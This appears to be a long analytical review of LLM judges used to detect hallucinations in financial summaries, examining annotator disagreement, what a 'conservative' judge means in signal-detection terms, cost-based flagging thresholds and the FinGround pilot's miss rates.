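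The 46.6% miss rate for bare magnitudes, such as "3.3 billion", may overstate how often the detector overlooks errors. The annotators disagreed mainly over whether a magnitude counts as a separate error when it is part of a currency figure such as "USD 3.3 billion". Of the detector's 34 misses, 32 were in summaries of texts that contained no absolute amounts, where the financially trained models nearly always invented currency figures. The detector probably caught many of the same numbers as currency figures and did not count them again as magnitudes.

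All three miss rates exclude the items on which the annotators disagreed. For implied claims, the 40 disputed items outnumber the 35 that both annotators called hallucinated. If all 40 were hallucinated, the true miss rate would be between 21%, if the detector caught them all, and 75%, if it caught none. In use, the detector would also run on unclear cases like these, which the 45.7% rate doesn't cover.

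The reported counts do not match either. Li and Liu calculate agreement from 200 judgements per level, but the items in the error analysis and the exclusions add up to 150. They also report 34 disagreements over bare magnitudes in one place and 24 in another. For implied claims, they report 50 and 40. The most likely explanation is that the error analysis covers three versions of the model instead of four, though Li and Liu do not say so. The fourth version would account for the missing 50 judgements and for 10 disagreements at each of the two levels.

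### Mistakes, vague rules and real ambiguity

When an expert and a judge disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, the labelling rule may not cover the case, or the wording may support two readings. If one of them made a mistake, the label should be corrected or whoever made the mistake should be retrained. If the rule doesn't cover the case, the rule should be improved and both sides should label the item again. If informed people still disagree, the answer key should record more than one acceptable label.

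Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, counted the causes of such disagreements in general fact-checking. They selected 344 of 1,749 examples from 14 public tests. In each, at least one of four LLMs had contradicted the human label and given reasons that LLM judges considered sound. Pairs of researchers then examined the reasons and concluded that the LLM was wrong in 68 cases, the human label was wrong in 117, and the other 159 were ambiguous.

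So the LLM was clearly at fault in only 20% of these conflicts. That share would be higher among all conflicts, because the selection had already removed verdicts with poor reasoning. Reading the LLM's reasons first may also have biased the researchers towards its verdicts. Even so, the result is a reason not to count every disagreement as the judge's error. When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous items, a specialised checker called MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models.

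When two sides always disagree in the same direction, the cause is often the labelling rule. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examines tests that were meant to measure whether answers are true, but where some automatic labels were based on whether answers matched a reference text. Those labels tended to mark correct extra details as hallucinations. When the researchers removed the extra details from a set of answers, the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. More careful labelling would not have helped, because the two sides were using different definitions of "hallucination".

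Annotators who follow a precise rule can agree very closely even if the rule doesn't suit the judge's intended use. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators labelled answers from 17 models with kappas between 0.94 and 0.98. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model presented it as fact. If the figure were wrong, "Harrow's sales were perhaps $480 million" would therefore count as an error but not a hallucination, though a compliance team would presumably want the judge to flag it.

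VeriGray, a test of summaries presented in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025), has a rule for hedges that is better suited to filings. If a document attributes a statement to an anonymous source, a summary that drops the uncertainty is unsupported. If the source is named, the summary can state the content with confidence. Under this rule, a summary of the Harrow sentence about the plant closure could omit "management believes", since management is a clear source. It would still need "may", which is part of what management believes. An analyst might reasonably want to keep both phrases, because a company's opinion of its own plans isn't independent evidence.

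VeriGray also separates claims that need outside knowledge from claims whose wording is ambiguous. In one example, a golfer wins a green jacket in the document and the Masters Tournament in the summary. The summary is supported only for readers who know that the jacket is the tournament's prize. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences needed outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% could be read in two ways that led to different labels. A rule about what outside knowledge labellers can use may therefore remove much of the apparent ambiguity. For financial documents, such a rule could let labellers use the fiscal calendar on a report's cover page to date a quarter.

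The 1% figure is probably too low for filings. VeriGray's documents came mainly from general summarisation and fact-checking datasets, whereas companies write risk disclosures with lawsuits in mind. The two annotators were also graduate students in language processing, who may have missed some ambiguities.

By this reasoning, most of the difficult wording in FinGround needs better rules. A rule for restated figures could require each claim to identify the filing it relies on, with the latest filing as the default. A rule for implied dates could let labellers and the judge infer the date from the nearest heading and table. "Approximately" needs a tolerance. Another rule could forbid summaries from presenting a possibility as a forecast, but a few claims, such as "Harrow faces steel shortages", would probably still have two possible readings.

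Guo and colleagues could test this on their own data by checking whether the three experts were unanimous on the 12 disagreements. If they were, GPT-4o probably made a mistake or applied a different rule. If they split two to one, one expert agreed with GPT-4o, which the consensus label doesn't show. Such splits would weaken the claim that GPT-4o is more conservative than "the experts" on such wording.

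### How a single verdict hides ambiguity

Test designers often remove disagreement before anyone can study it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), the researchers collected up to six labels per item when annotators disagreed. They later dropped several annotators whom a statistical model had rated as poor, which treats disagreement mainly as a sign of error. They then gave each answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received, so one doubtful sentence could get a whole answer labeled unfaithful. They plan to release the sentence labels, so others could combine them differently.

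In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue that LLM judges collapse ambiguity every time they label a borderline case. By this they mean that a term has several legitimate interpretations and the model settles on one without the discussion that people would normally have. Users see the label but no sign that the case was borderline. One of their examples is an automated assistant run by the US tax authority that asks yes/no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer can rely on its answer and later learn that the courts disagree.

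According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a detailed scoring guide only partly solves the problem. It can specify which meaning of a word applies, but it can't draw an exact boundary for every case. A bank could define "overstated" as "more certain than the source" and still have to decide whether "faces" is more certain than "could". If the judge decides this without flagging it, it sets part of the bank's policy on acceptable wording, and nobody at the bank has reviewed that decision.

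Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument is weaker for finance than for their main examples, which include "hate speech" and "harmful". People disagree about those terms because they hold different values, and the researchers think this disagreement can itself be useful. For restated figures, little is lost if a judge applies a fixed convention that the bank chose. Experts also reduce ambiguous cases to one reading when they vote on a consensus label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions do this all the time, and that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. They object more to choices that a model makes on a large scale without a traceable procedure or a way to appeal.

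A bank could reduce the problem by letting the judge return "depends on the reading" and give both readings. An expert would then record that the steel claim is supported if "faces" means "is exposed to" and unsupported if it means that shortages have begun. Scoring a judge against such labels requires statistics other than ordinary kappa, and a judge that notices ambiguity. Even when their instructions defined the categories, the LLMs that Ding, Luo and colleagues tested found few of the ambiguous sentences and mostly labelled the ones that needed outside knowledge as supported.

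Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system that gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy and sends a case to human reviewers if the verdicts differ. This method doesn't depend on the judge noticing the ambiguity. A bank could do the same with its definition of "supported" and use the cases sent for review to improve the definition. The method would still miss any claim on which the judge applied the same debatable reading under every paraphrase.

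## What it means for a judge to be conservative

A judge that can only answer yes or no has to lean one way on ambiguous claims. Guo and colleagues call GPT-4o "more conservative than domain experts on ambiguous constructs" and add that this raises precision but lowers recall somewhat. "Conservative" could mean that GPT-4o is less likely than the experts to flag an ambiguous claim as hallucinated, or the opposite, that it is less likely to certify one as supported.

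### Two opposite leanings

The Harrow filing supports the claim "Harrow faces steel shortages" on one reading of "faces" but not on the other. A judge that flags only clear errors passes the claim, while a judge that passes only clearly supported claims flags it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are hallucinated and 40 of the 1,000 are doubtful. Experts label 20 of the doubtful claims hallucinated and 20 supported. Two judges label the other 960 claims correctly, but one judge passes all 40 doubtful claims and the other flags them all.

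| | Precision, "hallucinated" positive | Recall, "hallucinated" positive | Precision, "supported" positive | Recall, "supported" positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to flag | 100% | 80% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Slow to certify | 83.3% | 100% | 100% | 97.8% |

Either judge therefore has high precision at some cost in recall, depending on which label is positive.

The same ambiguity exists in signal detection theory, which describes how observers tell a signal from noise. According to *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), an observer with a conservative bias tends to report "noise", and one with a liberal bias tends to report "signal". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

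> d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
>
> c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of signals that the observer reports, and FA is the share of noise that the observer mistakes for a signal. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer separates signal from noise. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal, and a positive c means the observer is conservative.

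The judge in the first invented table of 1,000 claims had a recall of 80% and flagged 5% of the supported claims. If the signal is a hallucination, its d′ is 2.49 and its c is 0.40, so it is conservative. If the signal is a supported claim, d′ stays the same but c becomes −0.40, so the same judge is liberal. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models confirm false claims about where a photo was taken, treats a true claim as the signal, so a conservative model in that study is biased against confirming claims.

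### Testing the statement on FinGround's own figures

Guo and colleagues' main results use "hallucinated" as the positive class. GPT-4o has a precision of 94.1% and a recall of 95.9% on FinHalu, so it does not seem to have gained precision by giving up recall. Recall divided by precision is the number of claims the judge flagged for each claim labeled hallucinated in the answer key, which here is 1.02. If the answer key consists of the experts' labels, as seems most likely, GPT-4o flagged about 2% more claims than the experts did.

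With about 20% of the 4,847 claims hallucinated, GPT-4o would have raised about 58 false alarms and missed about 40 hallucinations. A judge equally likely to make either error would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4o over-flags. With "supported" as the positive class, the same counts give a precision of 99.0% and a recall of 98.5%, so the statement about precision and recall is correct, although the difference is tiny.

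FinGround's small judge, which was trained on GPT-4o's labels, tends to flag some ambiguous wording as hallucinated even when it is supported. Hedges and restated figures account for roughly 57 of its false alarms. They account for at most about 13 of its misses, because Guo and colleagues attribute 86% of the misses to other causes. The small judge may have learned this tendency from GPT-4o, or it may interpret hedges less accurately than GPT-4o does.

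FinGround's design also favours this reading. FinGround does not treat unverifiable claims as supported, because that would confuse missing evidence with consistent evidence. It also calls GPT-4o's leaning acceptable for compliance, which would be strange if the judge let more hallucinations through.

It is still reasonable to read "conservative" in FinHalu as "slow to flag". Elsewhere in the paper, a false positive is a sound claim that the judge flags, so a reader would expect "precision" and "recall" to follow the same convention here. FinHalu's overall figures don't rule out this reading, because the statement covers only ambiguous constructs, and GPT-4o could flag too many ordinary claims but too few hedged ones.

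GPT-4o misses 4.1% of hallucinated claims but wrongly flags only about 1.5% of supported ones. With a hallucination as the signal, this gives a criterion, c, of about 0.2, which suggests that GPT-4o is slow to flag. False alarms still outnumber misses because supported claims are about four times as common. Guo and colleagues compare GPT-4o with the experts, so the ratio of flags seems the better test here, because it measures whether GPT-4o flags more claims than the experts do.

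Guo and colleagues do not report the direction of the 12 disagreements on the 200 examples, which would be more informative. If GPT-4o erred in the same way as the small judge, the nine disagreements over hedges and restated figures would mostly be false alarms, and the three over implied dates would mostly be misses. Even a 9–3 split would be too weak to show that GPT-4o leans toward false alarms. "Conservative" more likely means "slow to certify", but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

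Labels can also make a judge appear to flag too many answers. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) altered source passages to induce particular false claims, then labelled answers by whether they had adopted those claims. Judges seemed to raise many false alarms on answers that had avoided the claims. A human review of 25 such cases found no genuine false alarms. In 22 cases the answer contained some other error, in two the label was wrong, and one case was unclear.

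### Prompts and thresholds

An instruction such as "when in doubt, drop the claim" openly tells a judge which way to lean, but subtler wording can have the same effect. In *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a study of small hallucination detectors, one judge prompt reserves the favourable verdict for answers that are "fully supported", so a judge that follows it should flag doubtful answers. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM judges, uses a prompt that tells the judge to call an answer unfaithful only if it "clearly contradicts" the context or if the task requires the answer to be based on the context. A judge that follows this prompt should let doubtful answers pass on open questions, but it would have less room for leniency on a summary of a filing, which has to be based on the filing.

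*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its scoring guide. When a lenient guide replaced a strict one, four models changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts. At least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", and all four models changed more verdicts on ambiguous items than on clear ones.

Longer instructions can also shift the balance between lenient and strict errors, even when the instructions aren't obviously stricter. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was about equally accurate with a basic prompt (96.8%) and a long one (97.0%), but the lenient share of its errors fell from 82% to 50%. GPT-5.6 Terra made 22 lenient errors with either prompt, but its strict errors rose from 9 with the basic prompt to 56 with the long one. About 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were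 lenient with every prompt. A firm that edits its judge's prompt after testing may therefore make the judge more lenient or more strict, and it can't predict the effect from another model's results.

Some detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a claim counts as hallucinated. Researchers often summarise these detectors by their AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank hallucinated items above sound ones across all thresholds. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models with the same AUROC can have very different criteria.

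*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY, 2026) reports how many hallucinations detectors catch at fixed false-alarm rates between 1% and 15%. The detectors estimate a model's uncertainty without consulting a source document. Raising the permitted false-alarm rate from 5% to 15% let them catch many more hallucinations in answers to finance and law questions, but few more in summaries of financial texts. The detectors' scores barely separated faithful summaries from hallucinated ones, so a looser threshold mostly added false alarms.

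FinGround has a similar trade-off for wrong values within 5% of the true one. Guo and colleagues report that numerical tolerance thresholds catch 89% of these errors, while the small judge catches 71.4%, but the thresholds also raise the false-positive rate by 8.3 percentage points. For live use, they also plan to add confidence thresholds that suppress uncertain flags, so the system would flag less often.

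### Turning several verdicts into one label

When a judge has more than two verdicts, how conservative it is depends partly on the rule that converts them to yes or no. FinGround has no verdict for ambiguity, so an ambiguous claim counts as hallucinated unless the judge calls it supported. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which presents a family of language models for finance, uses a judge that can also answer "ambiguous", and its faithfulness score counts ambiguous claims as faithful.

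Suppose a judge labels six of an answer's ten claims supported, two ambiguous, one contradicted and one unsupported. The answer is 80% faithful if ambiguous claims count as faithful, and 60% if they count as hallucinated. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), which studies whether models abandon their answers under pressure, leaves out unclear verdicts. Leaving out the two ambiguous claims here would make the answer 75% faithful.

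That study also shows how a software error can make a judge appear to lean one way. Its first run recorded 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones for a very small model, because the program found the word "correct" inside "incorrect". The researchers noticed the error only because the result was implausibly good.

Combining repeated verdicts also has a large effect. Pawar and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for two separate judgements of each of their summaries of financial texts, and labelled a summary as hallucinated if either judgement found a hallucination. The table shows how this rule would affect the results of the judge with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming that 10% of claims are hallucinated and that errors in the two runs are independent.

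| Rule for flagging a claim | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict only | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Either of two verdicts is enough | 96% | 9.75% | 52% |
| Both verdicts must agree | 64% | 0.25% | 97% |

Two runs of the same model with the same prompt will share many errors, so the real effect would be smaller. Pawar and colleagues also used the combined verdicts as the answer key for their detectors, so any false alarm by either run became a "hallucination" that the detectors were supposed to find. Their prompt counts dropped qualifiers as a type of hallucination, which should make GPT-4.1 more likely to flag summaries that change "may" to "will".

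### The German central bank's eligibility check

In one system for the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, "conservative" clearly means slow to accept. The bank lends against collateral, so it must check each security's prospectus, which can be hundreds of pages long, against legal and financial criteria. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) automates a simplified version of this check with six criteria, which cover the currency, the type of instrument, the principal amount, repayment at maturity, the coupon and whether the security ranks below other debt.

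An LLM extracts the relevant wording, converts it to a standard form and interprets it. Ordinary code then combines the results with existing data about the security and, if the issuer has a base prospectus, with human annotations of it. The system accepts a security only if it meets all six criteria.

The test set has 285 annotated documents, of which 203 are eligible, and "eligible" is the positive class. Cohere's Command-R had 91% precision and 82% recall, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had 90% precision and 80% recall. An earlier system that relied on trained text classifiers had 70% precision and 76% recall.

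Recall is lower because a single failed criterion rejects the whole document. On eligible documents, Command-R's recall for the six individual criteria ranged from 89% to 100%. Multiplying the six figures gives 80%, close to the actual 82%. Hamotskyi and colleagues describe the result as a safety-oriented bias, in which the system sends an ambiguous document to a human reviewer instead of risking the acceptance of an ineligible security. However, the rule rejects any document from which the model fails to extract one of the facts, whether or not the document is ambiguous.

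Command-R is also less conservative than its precision suggests. It accepted about 10% fewer documents than were eligible, but it wrongly accepted 13% to 20% of the ineligible ones, similar to the 18% of eligible ones it wrongly rejected. The 13% to 20% is a range because the reported accuracy does not quite fit the reported number of eligible documents. Precision is high partly because most of the documents are eligible, and a system that accepted everything would have a precision of 71%. If only half were eligible and the error rates stayed the same, Command-R's precision would fall to between 80% and 87%.

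The study also uses an LLM judge, but only to compare extracted values with the annotations. The researchers have not tested that judge against human judgments, and the eligibility figures don't depend on it.

### Strict and lenient judges

Judges with the same instructions can differ greatly in strictness. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) had five LLM judges check 200 answers from each of two small models that coach dental hygiene students. The judges flagged 3.5% to 21.5% of the first model's answers as hallucinated, and 4.5% to 39% of the second's. Despite this spread, all five flagged the second model more often. No expert has graded the answers, so nobody knows which judge's rates are closest to the truth.

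A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't show how strict it is, because adding 100 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores from 12 LLM judges with human scores on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average deviation from the human scores varied by 219 points, yet their correlations with those scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. On another set of essays, the gap between the strictest and most lenient judges was 15–33% of the score range, while pairs of trained human raters differed by at most 1%. Twelve raters will usually spread out more than two, but that can't explain a difference this large.

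Researchers can estimate strictness separately from the quality of the items. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does so with a *many-facet Rasch model*, which predicts the odds that a rater gives one score instead of the score just below it:

> log-odds of the higher score = quality of the item − severity of the rater − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

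If several judges rate the same items, the model can separate the severity of a judge from the quality of the items. But a judge's severity can vary with the material. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one test and among the harshest on another. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 cases to see whether models' written reasoning acknowledged what had influenced their answers. The classifiers found acknowledgment in 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of cases. On the outputs of two models, however, the classifier that was strictest overall gave a higher rate than the one that was most lenient overall. A firm therefore has to measure a judge's severity on its own kind of documents.

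### Two judges of the same disclosures

*From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, November 2026) compares two recent judges in detail. Gun used language models to extract mentions of economic shocks, such as the 2008 financial crisis, from 15,600 10-K filings. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol then judged 700 of the extracted records. A record was valid if its quotation supported the event, the event affected the whole economy or sector, the label was right, and the filing described an actual effect on the company. Statements that an event "could" or "may" affect the company did not meet the last condition.

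The two judges gave the same verdict on 86% of the records, with a kappa of 0.69. Both rejected all 90 records in which Gun had planted a clear defect, so they disagreed only on less obvious cases. To compare their strictness, Gun gave both judges 60 records that Claude had already accepted twice. Claude accepted 57 of them again, and GPT accepted 42.

As Gun notes, this test favours Claude, because Claude's earlier verdicts determined which records were included. Across the four groups of records in the full audit, Claude's overall acceptance rate was only 1 to 7 percentage points higher than GPT's, but the difference depended on the type of record. GPT was stricter, and so more conservative, in all four groups on records that named a specific event, such as the financial crisis. On records with the catch-all label "other", it was more lenient than Claude in three groups and equally strict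 in the fourth.

Gun did not check these verdicts against human ones, but he compared the two models with people on a different task. In an earlier project, software had replaced inexact quotations with text from the filing, and two readers judged whether each of 100 replacements kept the original meaning. The readers agreed with each other on 83, and the two models, given the same instructions, agreed on 86. But on 6 of those 86, both readers had chosen a different label from the models. Comparing two judges can show that one is stricter than the other, but not that both lean the same way.

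## What false alarms and misses cost a compliance team

Guo and colleagues consider GPT-4o's leaning "acceptable for compliance applications", even though they think it lowers recall somewhat. They give no costs for false alarms or misses to support this. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, while a miss lets a wrong statement reach whoever relies on the answer. Lower recall is acceptable only where misses do little enough harm relative to false alarms, and in some compliance work they clearly do too much.

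### When a flag is worth raising

Let p be the probability that a claim is hallucinated. If the firm flags the claim, it wastes a review with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_FA. If it passes the claim, it lets a hallucination through with probability p, at a cost of C_miss. Flagging is cheaper on average when:

> (1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

Solving for p gives the threshold:

> p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

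If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the firm should flag any claim with more than a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, of being unsupported. That includes a claim with a 90% chance of being supported by the filing. A judge that picks the likelier label uses a threshold of 50%, which is right only if the two mistakes cost the same.

The formula leaves out the time reviewers spend on correct flags. Subtracting the cost of one review from the cost of a miss accounts for this time, but moves the threshold only from 1/21 to 1/20. Reviewers also fail to recognise some flagged hallucinations, which matters more. If they recognise half, a flag prevents half as much harm, and the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9%.

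Using the rule directly also requires probabilities that match how often claims are actually hallucinated. If a judge reports a 2% chance of hallucination for claims that turn out to be hallucinated 10% of the time, it will pass claims it should flag. Guo and colleagues have not yet formally assessed whether FinGround's confidence scores are accurate in this sense. A firm whose judge gives only yes/no verdicts can't set a threshold, but it can still choose a judge or prompt that errs toward the mistake that costs the firm less.

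### Cost ratios for three tasks

The ratios below are invented, since a firm would have to estimate its own, but they show how far the threshold can move.

| Task | Assumed cost of one miss | Flag if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Internal draft that an analyst will check again | 4 false alarms | 20% |
| High-volume alert queue | 20 false alarms | 4.8% |
| Published disclosure | 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% |

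A miss in an internal draft does little harm because somebody can still correct it. In a published disclosure, the same error could lead to a corrected filing, legal fees and claims from investors. Few judges could justify 99.9% confidence in a claim, so a person should check every claim in a disclosure and use the judge as a second check. Guo and colleagues call for mandatory human verification of all numerical claims wherever small errors have material consequences, which is hard to reconcile with a general statement that lower recall is acceptable for compliance.

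The effect of a false alarm on the alert queue is harder to price because it depends on how long the queue is. Reviewers can read only so many alerts a day. A false alarm takes a few minutes of their time when the queue is short, but in a long queue it can keep them from reaching a real hallucination that day.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the system does with the flagged claim. FinGround normally rewrites rejected claims, and Guo and colleagues found that 4.1% of 300 rewritten claims contained a new error. For high-stakes regulatory work, they offer a mode that removes rejected claims instead. Without rewriting, average accuracy on three financial tests fell from 71.2% to 63.8%. If the judge wrongly rejected Harrow's warning about steel shortages, the removal mode would delete it, and a reader might conclude that the company had disclosed no such risk.

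### Two judges, 1,000 claims

In an earlier example, two invented judges had kappas of 0.87 and 0.86 on the same 200 items, although one made only false alarms and the other only misses. The table shows how they would perform on 1,000 claims, 50 of them hallucinated, if their recall and specificity stayed the same. Costs are given as multiples of the cost of one false alarm.

| | Slow to certify | Slow to flag |
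|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 83.3% |
| Specificity | 90.6% | 100% |
| False alarms | 89 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 8 |
| Precision | 36% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 4 | 89 | 33 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 20 | 89 | 167 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | 89 | 8,333 |

The stricter judge is cheaper once a miss costs more than about 11 times as much as a false alarm. A team that publishes disclosures would want the stricter judge, and a team that circulates internal drafts would prefer the more lenient one. Kappa would badly mislead the disclosure team. Because sound claims are so common, the stricter judge's 89 false alarms lower its kappa to 0.49, while the more lenient judge misses eight errors and has a kappa of 0.90.

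The break-even ratio also depends on how common hallucinations are. It is about 2 if 20% of claims are hallucinated and about 56 if only 1% are. The same strict judge may therefore become too expensive when a firm switches to a more accurate model for writing answers.

The judge's true recall may be lower than 100%, because the sample contained only 72 hallucinated items. A judge that misses 4% of hallucinations would have about a 5% chance of catching all 72. At that rate, it would miss two of the 50 hallucinations, adding 2,000 to its cost for published disclosures. Its cost would still be far lower than the other judge's.

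When there are many flags to review, the number of reviewers can change which judge is better. Suppose a firm processes 100,000 claims a day, 5% of them hallucinated, and has ten reviewers who each read one flag a minute for eight hours, or 4,800 flags in total. The judge that is slow to certify would raise about 13,900 flags. The reviewers could read only about a third of them and, if they read in random order, would find about 1,700 of the 5,000 hallucinations. The judge that is slow to flag would raise about 4,200 flags, all correct. The reviewers could read them all, and only about 830 hallucinations would get through. The judge that is slow to certify lets fewer errors through only if the firm hires more reviewers (it would need 29 to read every flag) or can sort the flags so that the most likely hallucinations come first.

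A low-recall judge can be acceptable for compliance if the team is short of reviewers or misses do little harm. If GPT-4o instead leans towards withholding certification, which seems more likely, it suits teams for which misses do serious harm and which have enough people to read the extra flags.

### The recall lost by using a smaller judge

FinGround loses more recall by replacing GPT-4o with the small judge. On FinHalu, GPT-4o's recall is 95.9% and the small judge's is 90.2%. At a 5% hallucination rate, GPT-4o would miss about two hallucinations per 1,000 claims and the small judge about five. The small judge would also raise slightly more false alarms, about 17 compared with 14.

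Using the small judge instead of GPT-4o would save the firm about $11 per thousand claims. That many claims correspond to about 250 queries, and Guo and colleagues put the cost per query at $0.047 with GPT-4o and $0.003 with the small judge. The firm would also miss nearly three more hallucinations, so it would save roughly $4 for each additional miss. A missed hallucination probably costs more than that in any compliance task, since even a few minutes of an analyst's time cost more.

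The $4 figure doesn't make the small judge the better choice on cost unless its recall in live use is much closer to GPT-4o's than it was on FinHalu. A firm might still prefer the small judge because it answers in 3.8 seconds, compared with 8.2 for GPT-4o, and can run on the firm's own hardware.

### Four weeks with 24 analysts

Guo and colleagues also tried FinGround at a financial services firm. Over four weeks, 24 analysts in equity research and compliance submitted 1,847 queries about 43 annual and quarterly filings. The researchers report a false positive rate of 6.1%, based on the analysts' corrections, and a false negative rate of 3.8%, based on 27 misses the analysts reported. In a survey afterwards, 20 of the 24 rated the system at least 4 out of 5 for practical acceptability.

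The 3.8% is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues do not state what the denominator counts. The 27 misses are only 1.5% of the 1,847 queries, so the denominator must be about 710. It could be all the hallucinations that came to light during the pilot, which would make 3.8% a miss rate in the usual sense. But they also report that FinGround rewrites something in about 38% of queries, which would be about 700 of the pilot's. If those queries are the denominator, the figure is a poor measure of recall.

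The pilot had no control group answering the same queries without FinGround, so the results can't show whether analysts let fewer errors through when they used it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and call the results "qualitative design signals".

They are less cautious about *alert fatigue*, the tendency of people who see many false alarms to stop reading alerts carefully. They describe it as stable because analysts overrode FinGround at a weekly rate of 5.8% to 6.3%, with no significant trend. Attentive analysts could produce a steady rate, but so could analysts who had been accepting almost every flag since the first week. The false positive rate also comes from the analysts' corrections, so careless acceptance would make both figures look better than they should. The firm could have tested this by planting flags it knew to be wrong and counting how many the analysts rejected. Four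 weeks may also be too short for fatigue to develop.

### Misses that nobody reports

Analysts can report a miss only if they notice it, so the 27 reported misses are a minimum. FinGround's more convincing errors are more likely to go unnoticed, which makes its false negative rate look lower than it is.

FinGround's true miss rate could be well above 3.8% if the analysts overlooked some of its misses. If the denominator of 710 is the number of known hallucinations, FinGround caught about 683 of them, and the analysts noticed the other 27 or so. If it missed hallucinations at the same 9.8% rate as on FinHalu, there were about 74 misses, and the analysts noticed just over a third of them. If they noticed only a quarter, there were about 108 misses, and the true miss rate was about 14%.

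The unreported misses probably also differ in kind from the reported ones. Of the 27 reported misses, 56% involved calculated figures, which Guo and colleagues consider the hardest errors for people to catch. An analyst may spot the wrong name for a chief financial officer from memory, but has to find two numbers and divide them to spot a wrong margin. Calculated figures may well account for more than 56% of all misses.

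Comparisons within the pilot have the same weakness. The false negative rate was 5.2% on 15 filings with scanning errors or unusual formatting and 3.1% on the rest. Poor scans probably caused more misses because they disrupted the search for evidence. But if they also made answers harder for analysts to check, the analysts would have noticed a smaller share of those misses, and the real gap would be wider.

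To count unnoticed misses, somebody has to check a random sample of the claims the judge passed. Guo and colleagues recommend periodic spot-checks for live use but report none from the pilot.

### Figures that are nearly right

The small judge's recall of 71.4% on values within 5% of the true one is based on only 50 claims. Guo and colleagues give a margin of ±6.3 points, but for 50 independent claims it should be about twice that, so the true recall could plausibly be below 60% or above 80%.

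Most of the missed errors were figures that were off by up to 0.3 percentage points, or by up to 2% for currency amounts. For Harrow Tools, that could mean a gross margin of 35.3% instead of 35.0%, or net sales of $850 million instead of $840 million. Errors of this size look plausible, and $10 million can decide whether a company met its sales forecast.

The numerical tolerance rule catches 89% of such near-misses but adds 8.3 percentage points of false alarms. If that increase applies to all sound numerical claims and a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms, the trade is worthwhile under the cost rule when near-misses make up at least 2.3% of numerical claims. For an internal draft, with a ratio of 4, the threshold is about 10%, which near-misses are unlikely to reach. For a published disclosure, with a ratio of 1,000, it is 0.05%.

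Adding a judge can also increase the number of near-misses that get through. Guo and colleagues worry about *automation bias*, in which analysts come to trust the system and check less themselves. Suppose analysts who recalculate every figure catch 80 of 100 near-misses and let 20 through. If the firm adds the small judge and the analysts still recalculate the figures it passes, about 6 get through. If they trust the judge and stop recalculating those figures, 29 get through, which is more than without the judge.

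Over-reliance also changes the cost ratio. A miss in an internal draft does little harm only because an analyst will check the draft again. If the analyst sees "supported" and skips that check, the miss costs as much as an error at the next stage, so a threshold based on a ratio of 4 is too high.

### Why a benchmark score isn't enough

On 200 calculated claims from FinHalu, FinGround's full pipeline caught every error. In the pilot, calculated figures made up more than half of the reported misses, because the numbers FinGround needed were outside the passages it had retrieved. Its arithmetic may therefore have worked equally well in both settings.

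*Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, published in July 2026 by staff of the Italian consultancy Prometeia, argues from cases like this that banks should not approve a financial LLM system on benchmark performance alone. A benchmark tests a model on fixed items, but many failures arise between the parts of a deployed system. For example, a search may return a similar but irrelevant passage, or the system may fail to pass a doubtful case to a person. The paper treats a benchmark as a sample of known tasks, useful for comparing models and for initial screening. Before approving a system, a bank should also examine the system's data, design, governance and surrounding software.

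Two of their recommendations apply directly to judges. Before choosing a metric, a bank should define what counts as correct, incomplete or unsafe for each use, taking into account what errors would cost. It should also report the worst failures and the results for each category, because averages can hide rare but severe errors. Kappa, for instance, gives a misread "approximately" the same weight as an invented revenue figure.

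The paper also recommends new tests whenever a bank changes a model, a prompt or a search index. Guo and colleagues used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to label their training data. A bank that uses a newer model as its judge can't rely on their agreement figure, even if the newer model is better overall, because it may be more or less likely to flag hedged claims.

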